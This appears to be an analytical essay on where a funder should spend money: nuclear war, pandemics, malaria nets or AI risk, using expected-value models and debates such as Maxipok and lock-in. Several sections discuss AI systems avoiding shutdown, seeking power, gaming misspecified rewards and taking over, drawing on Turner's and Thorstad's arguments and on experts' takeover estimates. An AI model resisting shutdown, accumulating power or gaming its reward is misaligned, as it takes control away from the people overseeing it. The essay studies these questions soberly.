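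Every pandemic input in the table is invented. The 5% for AI comes from a survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). The assumptions that such a catastrophe would kill everyone and that $500 million would remove a thousandth of the risk are purely illustrative.

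| | Chance | Deaths | Share of risk that $500 million removes | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, experts | 5% | 400 million | 2.5% | 500,000 | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 1% | 400 million | 1.2% | 48,000 | $10,400 |
| Pandemic, invented | 2% | 400 million | 1% | 80,000 | $6,250 |
| AI, partly invented | 5% | 8 billion | 0.1% | 400,000 | $1,250 |

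If the benefits are proportional to spending, the funder's $20 million for the nuclear project would save an expected 20,000 lives using the experts' figures and about 1,900 using the superforecasters'.

These numbers are rough. If a nuclear catastrophe killed only 10 million people, the cost per life would be $40,000 on the experts' figures and about $417,000 on the superforecasters'. Multiplying median answers to separate questions also doesn't give the median of respondents' overall beliefs. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear war killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 at about 1.8%, which is a higher yearly rate than they gave two years later for a war killing only 10 million people. Either the risk fell between the two forecasts, or such forecasts can easily be off by a factor of two or more.

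The table also includes wars after AGI. On the funder's timeline, AGI is ten years away and about half of the nuclear risk up to 2045 comes before it, so counting only that half would double the cost per life. If AGI is three years away, the cost would be about six times as high, even if the network were running tomorrow.

The table shows how little AI work has to achieve to match the nuclear project. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill 20 times as many people as the nuclear war assumed here, so on the experts' figures, AI work has to take only one-twentieth as many percentage points off its risk. If that risk is 5%, $500 million would need to remove 0.125% of it. Nobody knows whether it would, but a funder who thinks it would has no reason to put nuclear war first, even when ignoring future generations.

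That changes if the AI catastrophe is a permanent loss of control in which few people die. Such a catastrophe adds little to a count of lives lost, however bad it is for the people who live through it.

### Comparison with global health

Kollin and colleagues say that saving a life with malaria nets costs "a few thousand dollars". At $5,000 per life, nets save fewer lives per dollar than the nuclear project if the experts' figures are right, but about twice as many if the superforecasters' are.

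In this case, bracketing can't help a funder who cannot choose between the two sets of forecasts. Nets are clearly better for the children they would save, and the nuclear project is clearly better for everyone else, so neither version of the rule excludes anyone. It is still unclear which option saves more lives in total. That uncertainty is about people alive today, so leaving out future generations doesn't remove it.

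The two also differ in how likely they are to work, which an expected value doesn't show. Nets are almost certain to save lives, while $500 million spent on the nuclear project has about a 1 in 800 chance of preventing a catastrophe by the experts' figures, and about 1 in 8,000 by the superforecasters'. Bracketing gives no extra weight to certainty, but a donor may want to.

### How much should a whole society spend?

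Governments in rich countries will pay far more than $5,000 to save a life. US agencies value a life at about $10 million. Jones, an economist, asks how much a society that values lives this highly should spend to reduce AI risk if it cares only about people already alive.

In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which arrives at the end of a period of about ten years. If the person spends x, the risk is

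δ(x) = δ₀[(1 − φ) + φe^(−αx)]

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α measures how effective the money is. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and V is the value of the person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. At $10 million a life, V is about 180. With what Jones considers cautious values, 0.01 for η and 1% for the risk, the right-hand side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

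The full calculation gives much larger numbers. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk, at most half of which can be removed by spending, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of this removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including risks from 0 to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs and was at least 1% in 65.1% of them.

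Spending nothing was best in 33.1% of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. Starting from the baseline, Jones finds that spending nothing is best if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if the money is only a fifth as effective.

But the baseline result looks too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs nearly 1.6 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per American. It lowers each person's chance of dying by 0.33 percentage points, which at $10 million a life is worth about $33,000. The model seems to include ten years of spending in the calculation of how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption in the cost.

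If we count ten years on both sides, the first dollar in the baseline buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. The share of runs that justify spending at least 1% of GDP would also fall well below 65%. But with a risk of 5%, the first dollar buys about $2.10 worth of safety, and the best amount is around 8% of GDP a year. A society that ignores future generations can still have good reason to spend heavily on reducing AI risk, but only if it thinks the risk is well above 1%.

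Jones notes that the same method would work for other existential risks. Based on the experts' figures and the assumed 400 million deaths, an average person has about a 0.25% chance of being killed in a nuclear war by 2045. Covid-19 had a death rate of around 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP while trying to avoid the disease.

None of this implies that the funder should prefer AI or nuclear work to malaria nets. A government that will pay $10 million to save a life should fund every project in the table, and on these figures it is probably spending far too little on all of them. But a donor who can save a life for $5,000 should fund only projects that save lives for about that much or less.

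### What is lost by ignoring later generations

If only living people count, a catastrophe that kills all eight billion of them is about 1% worse than one that kills 99% and leaves 80 million survivors. The usual concern about existential catastrophe is mostly about the difference between those two outcomes.

Even a small change in whose lives are counted has a large effect on optimal spending. Jones adds one future generation, as large as the present one, and values each new life at twice the remaining life of an average American today. This triples the stakes and raises average optimal spending from 8.1% of GDP to 18.4%.

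DiGiovanni has questioned how much force bracketing's advice has, because bracketing doesn't imply that later generations are unimportant. On the bleak view, the nuclear grant does 200 times as much harm to later generations as it does good to the living, and the funder still makes it. Impartial Partially replies that we accept this in ordinary cases. If saving a child were exactly as likely to have a huge good effect later as a huge bad one, we would save the child with no less conviction. But in that case the chances are known and the later effects have an expected value of zero, and the funder can't assume either about life after AGI.

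A small change in the funder's highest admissible credence in the bleak view can also bring later generations back into the calculation. If that credence is 81%, it is unclear whether the nuclear grant is good in total, so only people alive now count. If it is 80%, the total is positive on every admissible credence, so later generations count again, and the grant could be worth as much as 8.01 instead of 0.01.

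## The argument that larger problems outweigh the earlier risks

A funder might care about future generations, believe that the future after AGI is worth reaching, and still give nothing to prevent nuclear war because they think another problem matters much more. For some people that problem is AI catastrophe, which they think is more likely than nuclear catastrophe and would be more destructive. Others worry more that humanity will survive every danger and then use its resources badly.

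### The case for working only on AI

Longtermists, who think that most of what matters morally lies in the distant future, often argue that nearly all of them should work on AI. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. AGI will soon determine most of what happens afterwards, and the result will probably be either extremely good or extremely bad.
2. Nothing that could happen before AGI is at all likely to end humanity's future.
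3. So almost all the influence anyone has on the distant future comes from influencing how AGI goes.
4. The best way to do that is to work on AI directly, through safety research or policy.

The second step relies on how hard it is to kill everyone. A war or pandemic that killed 99% of people would leave 80 million alive, and some estimates put the smallest population that could recover at around 1,000. This seems right for nuclear war. Toby Ord, who estimated the main existential risks in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, pointed out in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, that there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction.

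But survivors also have to rebuild and eventually reach a good future. If s, the share of earlier catastrophes that permanently prevent this, is 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 100, a one-point cut in p is about nine times as valuable. A funder therefore can't ignore the difference between recovery being almost certain and being only likely.

The first step resembles an earlier prediction that failed. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that by the end of the century, barring something unforeseeable, humanity would be extinct, back in barbarism, or under a single world government with a monopoly on major weapons. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy mattered throughout. AGI may well change more than the atomic bomb did, but this precedent is a reason to be less confident in the first step.

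### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. The common claim that AI is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear weapons comes from these figures.

By 2024 Ord thought nuclear risk had risen, because of the war in Ukraine and the likelihood of a new arms race. Ord found it unclear whether AI risk had risen or fallen. Language models had absorbed a lot about human values, and governments had started to take the risk seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing each other. Ord gave no new estimates, saying that the old ones were rough (mostly rounded to the nearest factor of 10) and that none had changed much.

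A more alarming estimate came in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He also considers current risks low, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*.

Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, spoke as a private citizen in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He said the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports his estimate as near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps.

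| | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | 10% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | About 10% |

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, but a takeover could also leave billions alive.

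The periods the estimates cover differ even more, which makes the change since 2020 look larger than it is. The two-stage model needs q, the chance of catastrophe given that humanity reaches AGI. Ord started from roughly even odds that AI would outperform people at almost every task within the century, so his overall estimate of 1 in 10 implies about 1 in 5 if it does. Christiano sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover in that year requires superintelligence, his estimate for the full-speed case implies a q of over 30%. With W at 1,000 and X at 0, raising q from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the value of cutting p by one percentage point from 8.01 to 7.01. The much larger change is in how soon Christiano expects the danger.

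Some people think such figures do more harm than good. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complains that the public takes Hubinger's 10% for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a record of predicting one. Both points are true, and both also apply to extinction by nuclear war. The objection most weakens comparisons between the two risks. Rounding to the nearest factor of 10 can make each estimate about three times too high or too low, so from rounding alone, Ord's hundredfold gap could be anywhere from tenfold to a thousandfold.

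### Would AI systems seek that much power?

High estimates of takeover risk often depend on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will try to get it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful but thinks this isn't enough to show that AI will probably disempower humanity. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because other things matter besides the many goals that money would help achieve. The argument needs a much stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many intelligent agents would pursue power so far that success would be an existential catastrophe.

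The usual informal argument is that developers will give AI systems the wrong goals by accident. There are many small examples. One system, rewarded for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests.

Thorstad replies that these were simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. GPT-4o was asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is rather weak evidence, because a model's answer about an imaginary case shows that it knows what people would find acceptable. Ord had already granted that in 2024, and thought the remaining problem was to make AI systems care about what they know.

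There is also a mathematical argument, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. An agent that values being switched off at 3 and every other state it could reach at 2 or less will let people switch it off. If we rearrange the values so that another state is worth 3 and being switched off is worth 1, the agent will avoid shutdown. Most rearrangements favour staying on, because only one of the states the agent could reach is being switched off. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents normally avoid shutdown, and conjecture that they would also tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.

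Thorstad's best reply is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. Dreamland contains more states than the rest of the world, so by Turner's reasoning most agents would go there and stay. Either we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or counting rearrangements tells us very little about what an agent will do. Thorstad also notes that there are far more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. An agent's values depend on how it learned them, which Turner's model leaves out.

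Thorstad's paper shows that two leading arguments don't establish their conclusion, but it doesn't estimate the risk. A funder could accept the whole paper and still put q at several per cent, because AI training is poorly understood.

### What a hundredfold gap implies

Suppose Ord's figures are right, so that p is 0.001 for nuclear war and q is 0.1 for AI, with N still at 1, W at 1,000 and X at 0. Per percentage point removed, reducing either risk is then worth nearly the same, 9.01 for nuclear war and 9.99 for AI. But the nuclear risk is only a tenth of a percentage point in total. If each grant removes a tenth of the risk it addresses, the AI grant is worth 9.99, which is 111 times as much as the nuclear grant's 0.09.

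The hundredfold gap in probability implies a similar gap in the value of spending only if the same money removes the same *share* of each risk. Ord's figures give no reason to think it does. The share depends on how hard the problem is and how much other people already spend on it, since they have probably funded the best projects first.

Suppose every doubling of spending on a risk removes the same share of that risk. An extra dollar then does less good the more is already being spent. If the world spent $5 billion a year on AI safety and $100 million on preventing nuclear war (both figures are invented), an extra dollar would remove 50 times as large a share of nuclear risk as of AI risk, and the AI grant's advantage would fall from 111 to about 2.2. The nuclear grant would do more good if nuclear risk were also more than about 2.2 times as easy to reduce.

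Funding for work on nuclear risk has in fact been falling. The MacArthur Foundation provided about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction before it withdrew. Ord says that experts had to leave the field when the world needed them more than at any time in three decades. If total funding fell by 45% and the doubling rule holds, the next dollar would do about 1.8 times as much good as before.

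It is hard to say whether AI risk is easier to reduce. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security, and thinks this would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. That could reduce the risk by a very large amount, but a donor can't bring it about with money alone, and the same is true of an arms treaty.

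Timing strengthens the case for prioritising AI risk. Ord's estimate for nuclear war covers a whole century, but only the part before AGI counts as an earlier risk. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord gave 2038 as a median date for AI powerful enough to take over the world. If nuclear risk is spread evenly over the century, about an eighth of it comes before then, and AI's advantage of 111 grows to more than 900. The gap is much smaller for pandemics. On Ord's figures, removing a given share of AI risk is worth about three times as much as removing the same share of a century's pandemic risk, or 28 times as much if only the years before 2038 count. Differences in the cost of reducing the two risks could easily be larger than either ratio.

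A funder persuaded by Thorstad might lower q to 1%. Removing a tenth of AI risk would still be worth about ten times as much as removing a tenth of a century's nuclear risk. The AI-first argument can therefore hold even if the funder is quite sceptical about AI risk, but it still requires evidence about what the money would achieve.

### Outweighed but still useful

Some defenders of other causes reply that AI differs from earlier dangers only in degree. A nuclear war next year would also make most other work pointless, but nobody concludes that everyone should stop their current work to try to prevent one. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, work on other problems keeps about 90% of its value, because it still matters if the catastrophe doesn't happen.

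This is a good answer to the claim that AI makes other work less valuable. But the argument for putting AI first requires only that AI outweigh that work, which may be true even if a nuclear project keeps all of its value.

Defenders of other causes can accept this and still ask funders to compare particular grants, treating the importance of AI as a whole as only one input. AI projects range from useful safety research to work that accidentally speeds up the development of dangerous systems, and the average one may be worse than the best nuclear-risk project. Preventing a war might also make AGI go better.

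### Surviving without flourishing

A different argument implies that both grants should have lower priority. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill compares two ways of losing most of what the future could offer. Humanity might fail to survive, or it might survive without flourishing.

The expected value of the future is then the chance of survival multiplied by the average value of a surviving future, as a share of the best possible one. If these are 80% and 10%, the expected value is 8% of the best possible. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

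That calculation compares the gains from solving each problem completely, which no funder can do. The gap is narrower for small improvements. Raising survival from 80% to 81% adds 0.1 points to the total, while raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to 11% adds 0.8. If the funder could improve either factor by the same proportion, the gains would be identical. So the case for working on flourishing also depends on how much funding can improve each factor.

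In the two-stage model, this work raises W. With p at 0.02 and q at 0.2, humanity has a 78.4% chance of reaching the good outcome, so making that outcome 1% better is worth 7.84, nearly as much as lowering p by one percentage point.

### Maxipok

Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Maxipok* rule, anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that the rule leaves out too much and that following it can even do harm.

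They split the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids one. If an action changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, the expected value changes by

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, where catastrophe has a value of zero. The second is the gain from making the future better if catastrophe is avoided. Maxipok includes only the first term.

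In the main example, terrorists can now make biological weapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance that they will kill everyone this way this century. The choice is whether to create a strong world government, which would reduce this chance to zero but would also make authoritarian control permanent and lower the value of civilisation by 5% from then on.

If the future is worth 100 without the government, the first term is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The total is −4, so the government makes things worse, though it would be the right choice under Maxipok. The government would be worth having only if it made the future less than 1% worse.

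The same trade-off could arise with nuclear weapons. In the original two-stage example, the whole future is worth about 785. A world government that removed the 2% earlier risk but lowered W by 5% would reduce that to 761. A programme of crisis communication does not lower W, and this argument does not make it less valuable. In Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, MacAskill and Assadi say that work on existential risk loses none of its absolute value, but that other work may outweigh it.

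### Are futures either very good or worthless?

Maxipok would be a good rule if improving a surviving future were impossible or barely worth the effort. That would be the case under what MacAskill and Assadi call *Dichotomy*, the premise that possible futures fall into two clusters, one with almost no value and one with very high value, and that nothing we do can move the future outside them. If so, all we can do is make the high-value cluster more likely.

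One reason to believe this is that decent societies might all improve until they are close to the best possible. Bostrom has suggested something like it. But MacAskill and Assadi imagine an immortal dictator with all the power in the world, who might learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing any argument that could change their mind.

Another possible defence of Maxipok is that value has a fairly low upper limit, so most surviving futures come close to it. A hundred billion free and happy people, for example, might be close to the best possible outcome. But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. MacAskill and Assadi calculate that if one happy solar system is close to the best possible outcome, and roughly 10²² star systems are within reach, then any chance of the worst outcome much above 1 in 10²²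 makes human survival bad in expectation. A funder who relied on this defence would have to conclude that preventing extinction does harm.

The best uses of resources may be thousands of times better than nearly all the others, in which case any future without them is close to worthless by comparison. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, our perception of light and sound grows much more slowly than their physical intensity. MacAskill and Assadi don't think anyone knows whether the best uses of resources are that much better than the rest.

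They also make two general arguments against Dichotomy, the stronger of which is that different groups may divide the future's resources. If one group uses 30% of them in the best possible way and the others create almost nothing of value, the future achieves about 30% of its potential. With a different split, it could just as well achieve 5% or 70%. Slightly increasing the share held by people with better values would therefore improve the future, even if it prevented no catastrophe.

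Their other argument is that we should be uncertain about all these questions. Averaging a distribution that has two sharp peaks with others that don't gives one with plenty of probability in the middle. MacAskill and Assadi admit that this is too simple, because the views that support Dichotomy might also imply much higher stakes and so dominate the average. They answer that such reasoning never stops. If a view on which the best futures are a thousand times better should dominate one on which they are ten times better, then a view on which they are a hundred thousand times better should dominate both. This is a real problem for weighting views by their stakes, but it doesn't tell us what the right average is. Most of the support for their conclusion comes from their argument about the division of resources.

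### Washing out and lock-in

Maxipok's defenders might also argue that only catastrophes have permanent effects. Wars, revolutions and changes in moral values seem enormous at the time, but they may make no difference in a million years.

MacAskill and Assadi point out that even if this were true, it would support maximising the chance that *some* civilisation descended from humanity survives, rather than Maxipok. An AI that killed everyone and survived would count as such a civilisation, so AI alignment would no longer be a top priority. A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave no successor. The claim that everything else washes out therefore supports the nuclear grant more than the AI grant, provided that nuclear war could cause extinction.

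But they don't think the claim is true. They think this century may well bring *lock-in*, in which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and that this is at least as likely as extinction. AGI is one route to lock-in, because whoever controls an AI system that enforces a constitution could make a set of laws permanent. The system can copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check them for changes.

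Space settlement is the other route. Star systems are so far apart that a group holding one could probably defend it against a much stronger attacker. If so, the first division of space between groups might last indefinitely, as might each group's values within its own territory.

Smaller events could matter because they affect who is in charge when lock-in happens. A dictator might take power for ten years, use them to secure another twenty, and still be in power when AGI makes the regime permanent. This is a plausible answer to the washing-out objection, but it depends on technology that doesn't exist yet, and no institution has lasted nearly as long as such a regime would have to.

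### What the funder would have to know

Lock-in makes both improvements and mistakes last, so a funder who wants to make the future after AGI better needs some idea of what "better" would mean there. If the indeterminacy argument is right, we lack this kind of knowledge.

Adding 10 to W is worth 7.84 on the bleak view, where W is only 200 and F is negative, just as it is on the hopeful view. So the funder only needs to know that one surviving future would be better than another, not whether either is better than extinction. The indeterminacy argument didn't apply to the AI grant for much the same reason.

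These comparisons can still be difficult because we may not know whether a change would make the future better or worse. The world government in the example was a bad idea because we assumed it would make the future 5% worse. If it instead banned cruelty that a divided world would tolerate, it might make the future 5% better, and the total would go from 99 to 105. Legal rights for digital minds raise the same problem, since they could prevent suffering on a vast scale or give political power to machines that feel nothing.

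Some of the proposals in *Beyond Existential Risk* need less of this knowledge. They include a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, clauses that make major treaties lapse unless governments renew them, and more time for moral debate before anyone makes an irreversible decision. All of these leave the choice to people who may know more, so the funder doesn't have to decide now what the best future looks like. They could still go wrong if those people have worse values than ours.

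Instead of Maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi recommend working on "grand challenges", which they define as events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Ord's estimate of the risk from nuclear war over a century, 1 in 1,000, is almost exactly at that threshold. Nuclear war falls well below it if we count only the eighth of that risk that comes before 2038, unless a war would also change how AGI goes. Pandemics qualify either way, at 1 in 30 over the century and about 1 in 250 before 2038.

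## The argument that aligned AGI would remove the earlier risks

A funder might also decide not to fund work on nuclear war and pandemics because they expect AGI to deal with both. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) says an aligned superintelligence could help governments coordinate to avoid war and could counter new biological weapons. If that is right and AGI is only a few years away, the earlier risks are temporary, and long-term projects to reduce them may waste money.

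### State risks and step risks

The argument relies on a distinction from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A *state risk* comes from being in a dangerous condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. A *step risk* comes from moving from one condition to another and doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. If nobody can deflect them, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Nuclear war is also a state risk, because it could happen in any year that countries have nuclear weapons.

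AGI is the standard example of a step risk. Its arrival either causes a catastrophe or goes well, and on the optimistic view an aligned AGI would prevent all other catastrophes. People have a reason to escape a state risk quickly, because the danger accumulates for as long as they are exposed to it, but they have no general reason to hurry or postpone a step.

Engineered pandemics are harder to classify. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk*, a 2022 report, counts them as step risks because they come from a new technology. But people won't forget how to design a virus once they have learned, so the danger will last as long as defences are inadequate.

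### How exposure grows

If a catastrophe has a constant rate of λ a year and AGI is T years away, the chance that it happens before AGI is

p = 1 − exp(−λT)

Here exp(−λT) is the chance of getting through all T years safely. Multiplying λ by T gives nearly the right total risk when that risk is small, but the result is too high when the risk is large. For example, a rate of 1% a year for a century gives a total risk of 63%, not 100%.

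At 0.2% a year, p is 1.0% if AGI is five years away and 5.8% if it is thirty years away. A grant that halved the yearly risk until AGI would remove 0.5 percentage points in the first case and 2.9 in the second. So a funder who starts to expect AGI much sooner has a reason to give less weight to earlier risks, even if its estimate of the yearly nuclear risk hasn't changed.

However, a shorter wait for AGI reduces the total danger of nuclear war only if AGI ends that danger. Otherwise the other 25 years of risk come after AGI instead of before it.

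### What it is worth to survive until AGI

If AGI does end the danger, reaching it safely becomes much more valuable. If the risk stayed at 0.2% a year for ever, civilisation would last another 500 years on average. If AGI cut the risk to a hundredth of that, the average would be 50,000 years. Assuming q is 0.2 and an AI catastrophe would leave nothing of value, F rises from 400 to 40,000 years of the present world.

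The table shows how many years a grant would add, on average, if it halved the yearly risk until AGI. It counts only the years after AGI.

| | The danger continues after AGI | AGI cuts it a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in 5 years | 2.0 | 199 |
| AGI in 30 years | 11.5 | 1,147 |

Expecting AGI in five years instead of thirty makes the grant about six times less valuable, but expecting AGI to end the danger makes it a hundred times more valuable. Someone who changes their mind in both ways should think the grant is worth about 17 times more than before.

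The expectation that AGI will solve a problem is therefore a poor reason to neglect the risk of a nuclear war that could happen next year, but a much better reason not to build a vaccine factory that would open in 2045, because AGI would make the factory less useful.

If aligned AGI ends the danger, the nuclear grant still ranks the same against the AI grant. Lowering q by a point also becomes a hundred times more valuable, because it too gives people a better chance of reaching the long, safe future. Both grants become more valuable relative to malaria nets, at least for a funder who counts future generations.

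### What would have to be true

The large numbers in the table depend on AGI making the world safe. This was the only argument for the time of perils that Thorstad set aside. David Bernard took it up in *Charting the precipice* (2023), a report for Rethink Priorities. Bernard tested the claim that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly more valuable than anything else, and collected 18 premises that the claim might need.

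| Group | Premises | Main claims |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk is high now | 1–6 | People will build and deploy powerful AI, alignment is hard, and some misaligned systems could permanently disempower humanity. Other risks are serious but won't certainly kill everyone first. |
| Aligned AI greatly reduces the risk | 7–11 | Aligned AI can solve the other risks and stop misaligned AI. It stays aligned, bad actors never control it, and no unknown danger gets past it. |
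| The future is big and good | 12–16 | AI helps create a lot of value, the lives of humans, animals and digital minds are good enough, and aliens don't interfere. |
| Moral framework | 17–18 | Value adds up across lives, and future lives don't count for much less than present ones. |

Bernard calls the list a brainstorming exercise and accepts that some premises may be unnecessary. The funder doesn't need all of them. For example, if alignment turned out to be easy, Bernard's third premise would be false, but q would be lower and the nuclear grant would be worth more. The five premises in the second group matter most here because they describe how AGI would end the danger.

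The seventh premise is that aligned AI could solve the other existential risks. It would have to bring them close to zero and keep them there indefinitely, which is much harder than reducing them. AI might predict the eruption of a supervolcano without being able to prevent it. Bernard expects wars between great powers to be even harder to prevent, and notes that AI could make them more likely by speeding up arms races. Developers may also have to make their systems less capable to keep them aligned, which would make those systems less able to solve other problems.

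The risk from pandemics depends heavily on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Bernard sees two ways AI could keep people safe. New technology might happen to favour defence, or at least not favour attack, but nobody can tell in advance whether it will. If attack has the advantage, AI might still stop anyone from using the weapons, but that could require more surveillance than people would tolerate.

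Faster research doesn't obviously help defenders more than attackers. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents a thought experiment in which a century of discoveries is compressed into a decade. The last century's discoveries include penicillin, but also biological weapons and the atomic bomb.

An AI that could prevent wars might not be allowed to. "Aligned" may only mean that the system does what its developers want, and Bernard's tenth premise is that nobody with bad intentions ever gets control of such a system. But a nuclear war doesn't require bad intentions. If the United States and China each had an AGI that did what its government wanted, the two countries could still go to war over Taiwan.

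An aligned AI might also be able to stop a misaligned one that somebody builds later. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, is fairly hopeful about this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and expects carefully built systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that other people build carelessly or misuse. Bernard asks what freedoms people might have to give up for that protection.

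The eleventh premise is that there are no unknown dangers, or at least that AI will find them in time. A list of existential risks from 1925 would probably have left out nuclear war and engineered viruses. If new technologies keep appearing, new threats may too. AI would find some of these threats sooner than we would, but it would also help create them.

Bernard quotes a more optimistic view from the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks it quite likely that the rate of extinction will approach zero "within a few centuries if civilization survives". That would be enough for a very long future, but the funder hopes for a much faster decline. If a risk of 0.2% a year continued for two centuries after AGI, the cumulative risk would be 33%, and most of the danger of nuclear war would still be ahead when AGI arrived.

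### Multiplying the premises together

To show how quickly doubts add up, Bernard supposes that all 18 premises are necessary and independent. If each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.5¹⁸, or 0.00038%. With 75% for each, it is 0.56%. With 25%, it is about 0.0000000015%, though Bernard gives 0.00000015%, which is a hundred times too high.

These numbers are very misleading if the premises tend to be true or false together, as many of them probably do. An AI that can prevent pandemics is also more likely to be able to stop misaligned AI, spot unknown dangers and create a lot of value.

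For example, suppose there is an even chance that AI will be extremely capable and well governed. If it is, each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Every premise still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all 18 are true is about 7.5%, nearly 20,000 times higher than if they were independent. Bernard recognises the problem and says the calculation is only an illustration.

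Using only the five premises about how AI would reduce risk also makes a large difference. If each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 3.1% when they are independent and about 30% when they are linked as in the last example.

If AGI had even a 3.1% chance of cutting the risk a hundredfold, and otherwise left it unchanged, the average future after a good transition would last about 2,050 years instead of 500. The nuclear grant would then be roughly four times as valuable. But about three-quarters of its value would come from that 3.1% chance, and Bernard warns that relying on small probabilities of enormous value can lead to fanaticism, in which tiny chances of vast benefits decide everything. A funder who is uncomfortable with that should give the long future after AGI much less weight, but still has the ordinary reasons to prevent a war.

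### Which problems AI could solve

Researchers at Rethink Priorities also suggest a way to judge whether AI will solve a particular problem. They ask what kinds of progress the solution needs, such as innovation, economic change, cultural change, or new laws and political agreements. The more kinds the solution needs, the less likely AI is to achieve it alone. They also ask whether AI is good at each kind, whether it will also help those working against the solution, and how soon the existing project would produce results.

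Malaria passes this test fairly well. Better drugs and vaccines would help a lot, and the researchers point out that there is no malaria industry to use AI against these advances. But even in medicine, innovation alone isn't always enough. Treatments for HIV are extremely good, yet political changes in the United States have removed much of the money and infrastructure that got them to patients.

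Pandemic defence also needs innovation, but it depends on factories, laws on who can order dangerous DNA, and people willing to take a new vaccine as well. Anyone trying to start a pandemic could also use AI. Nuclear war seems to be the hardest of the three for AI to solve. Governments have known for decades how to dismantle a warhead, but they don't trust each other enough to do it. AI might help inspectors check that a rival is keeping an agreement, but governments would have to sign one first.

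AI will very likely be capable of innovation. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. More recently, Clark reported in *Import AI 480* that a start-up called Physical Superintelligence had used AI to prove a conjecture in quantum physics. Clark thinks it is quickly becoming unremarkable for computers to extend human knowledge.

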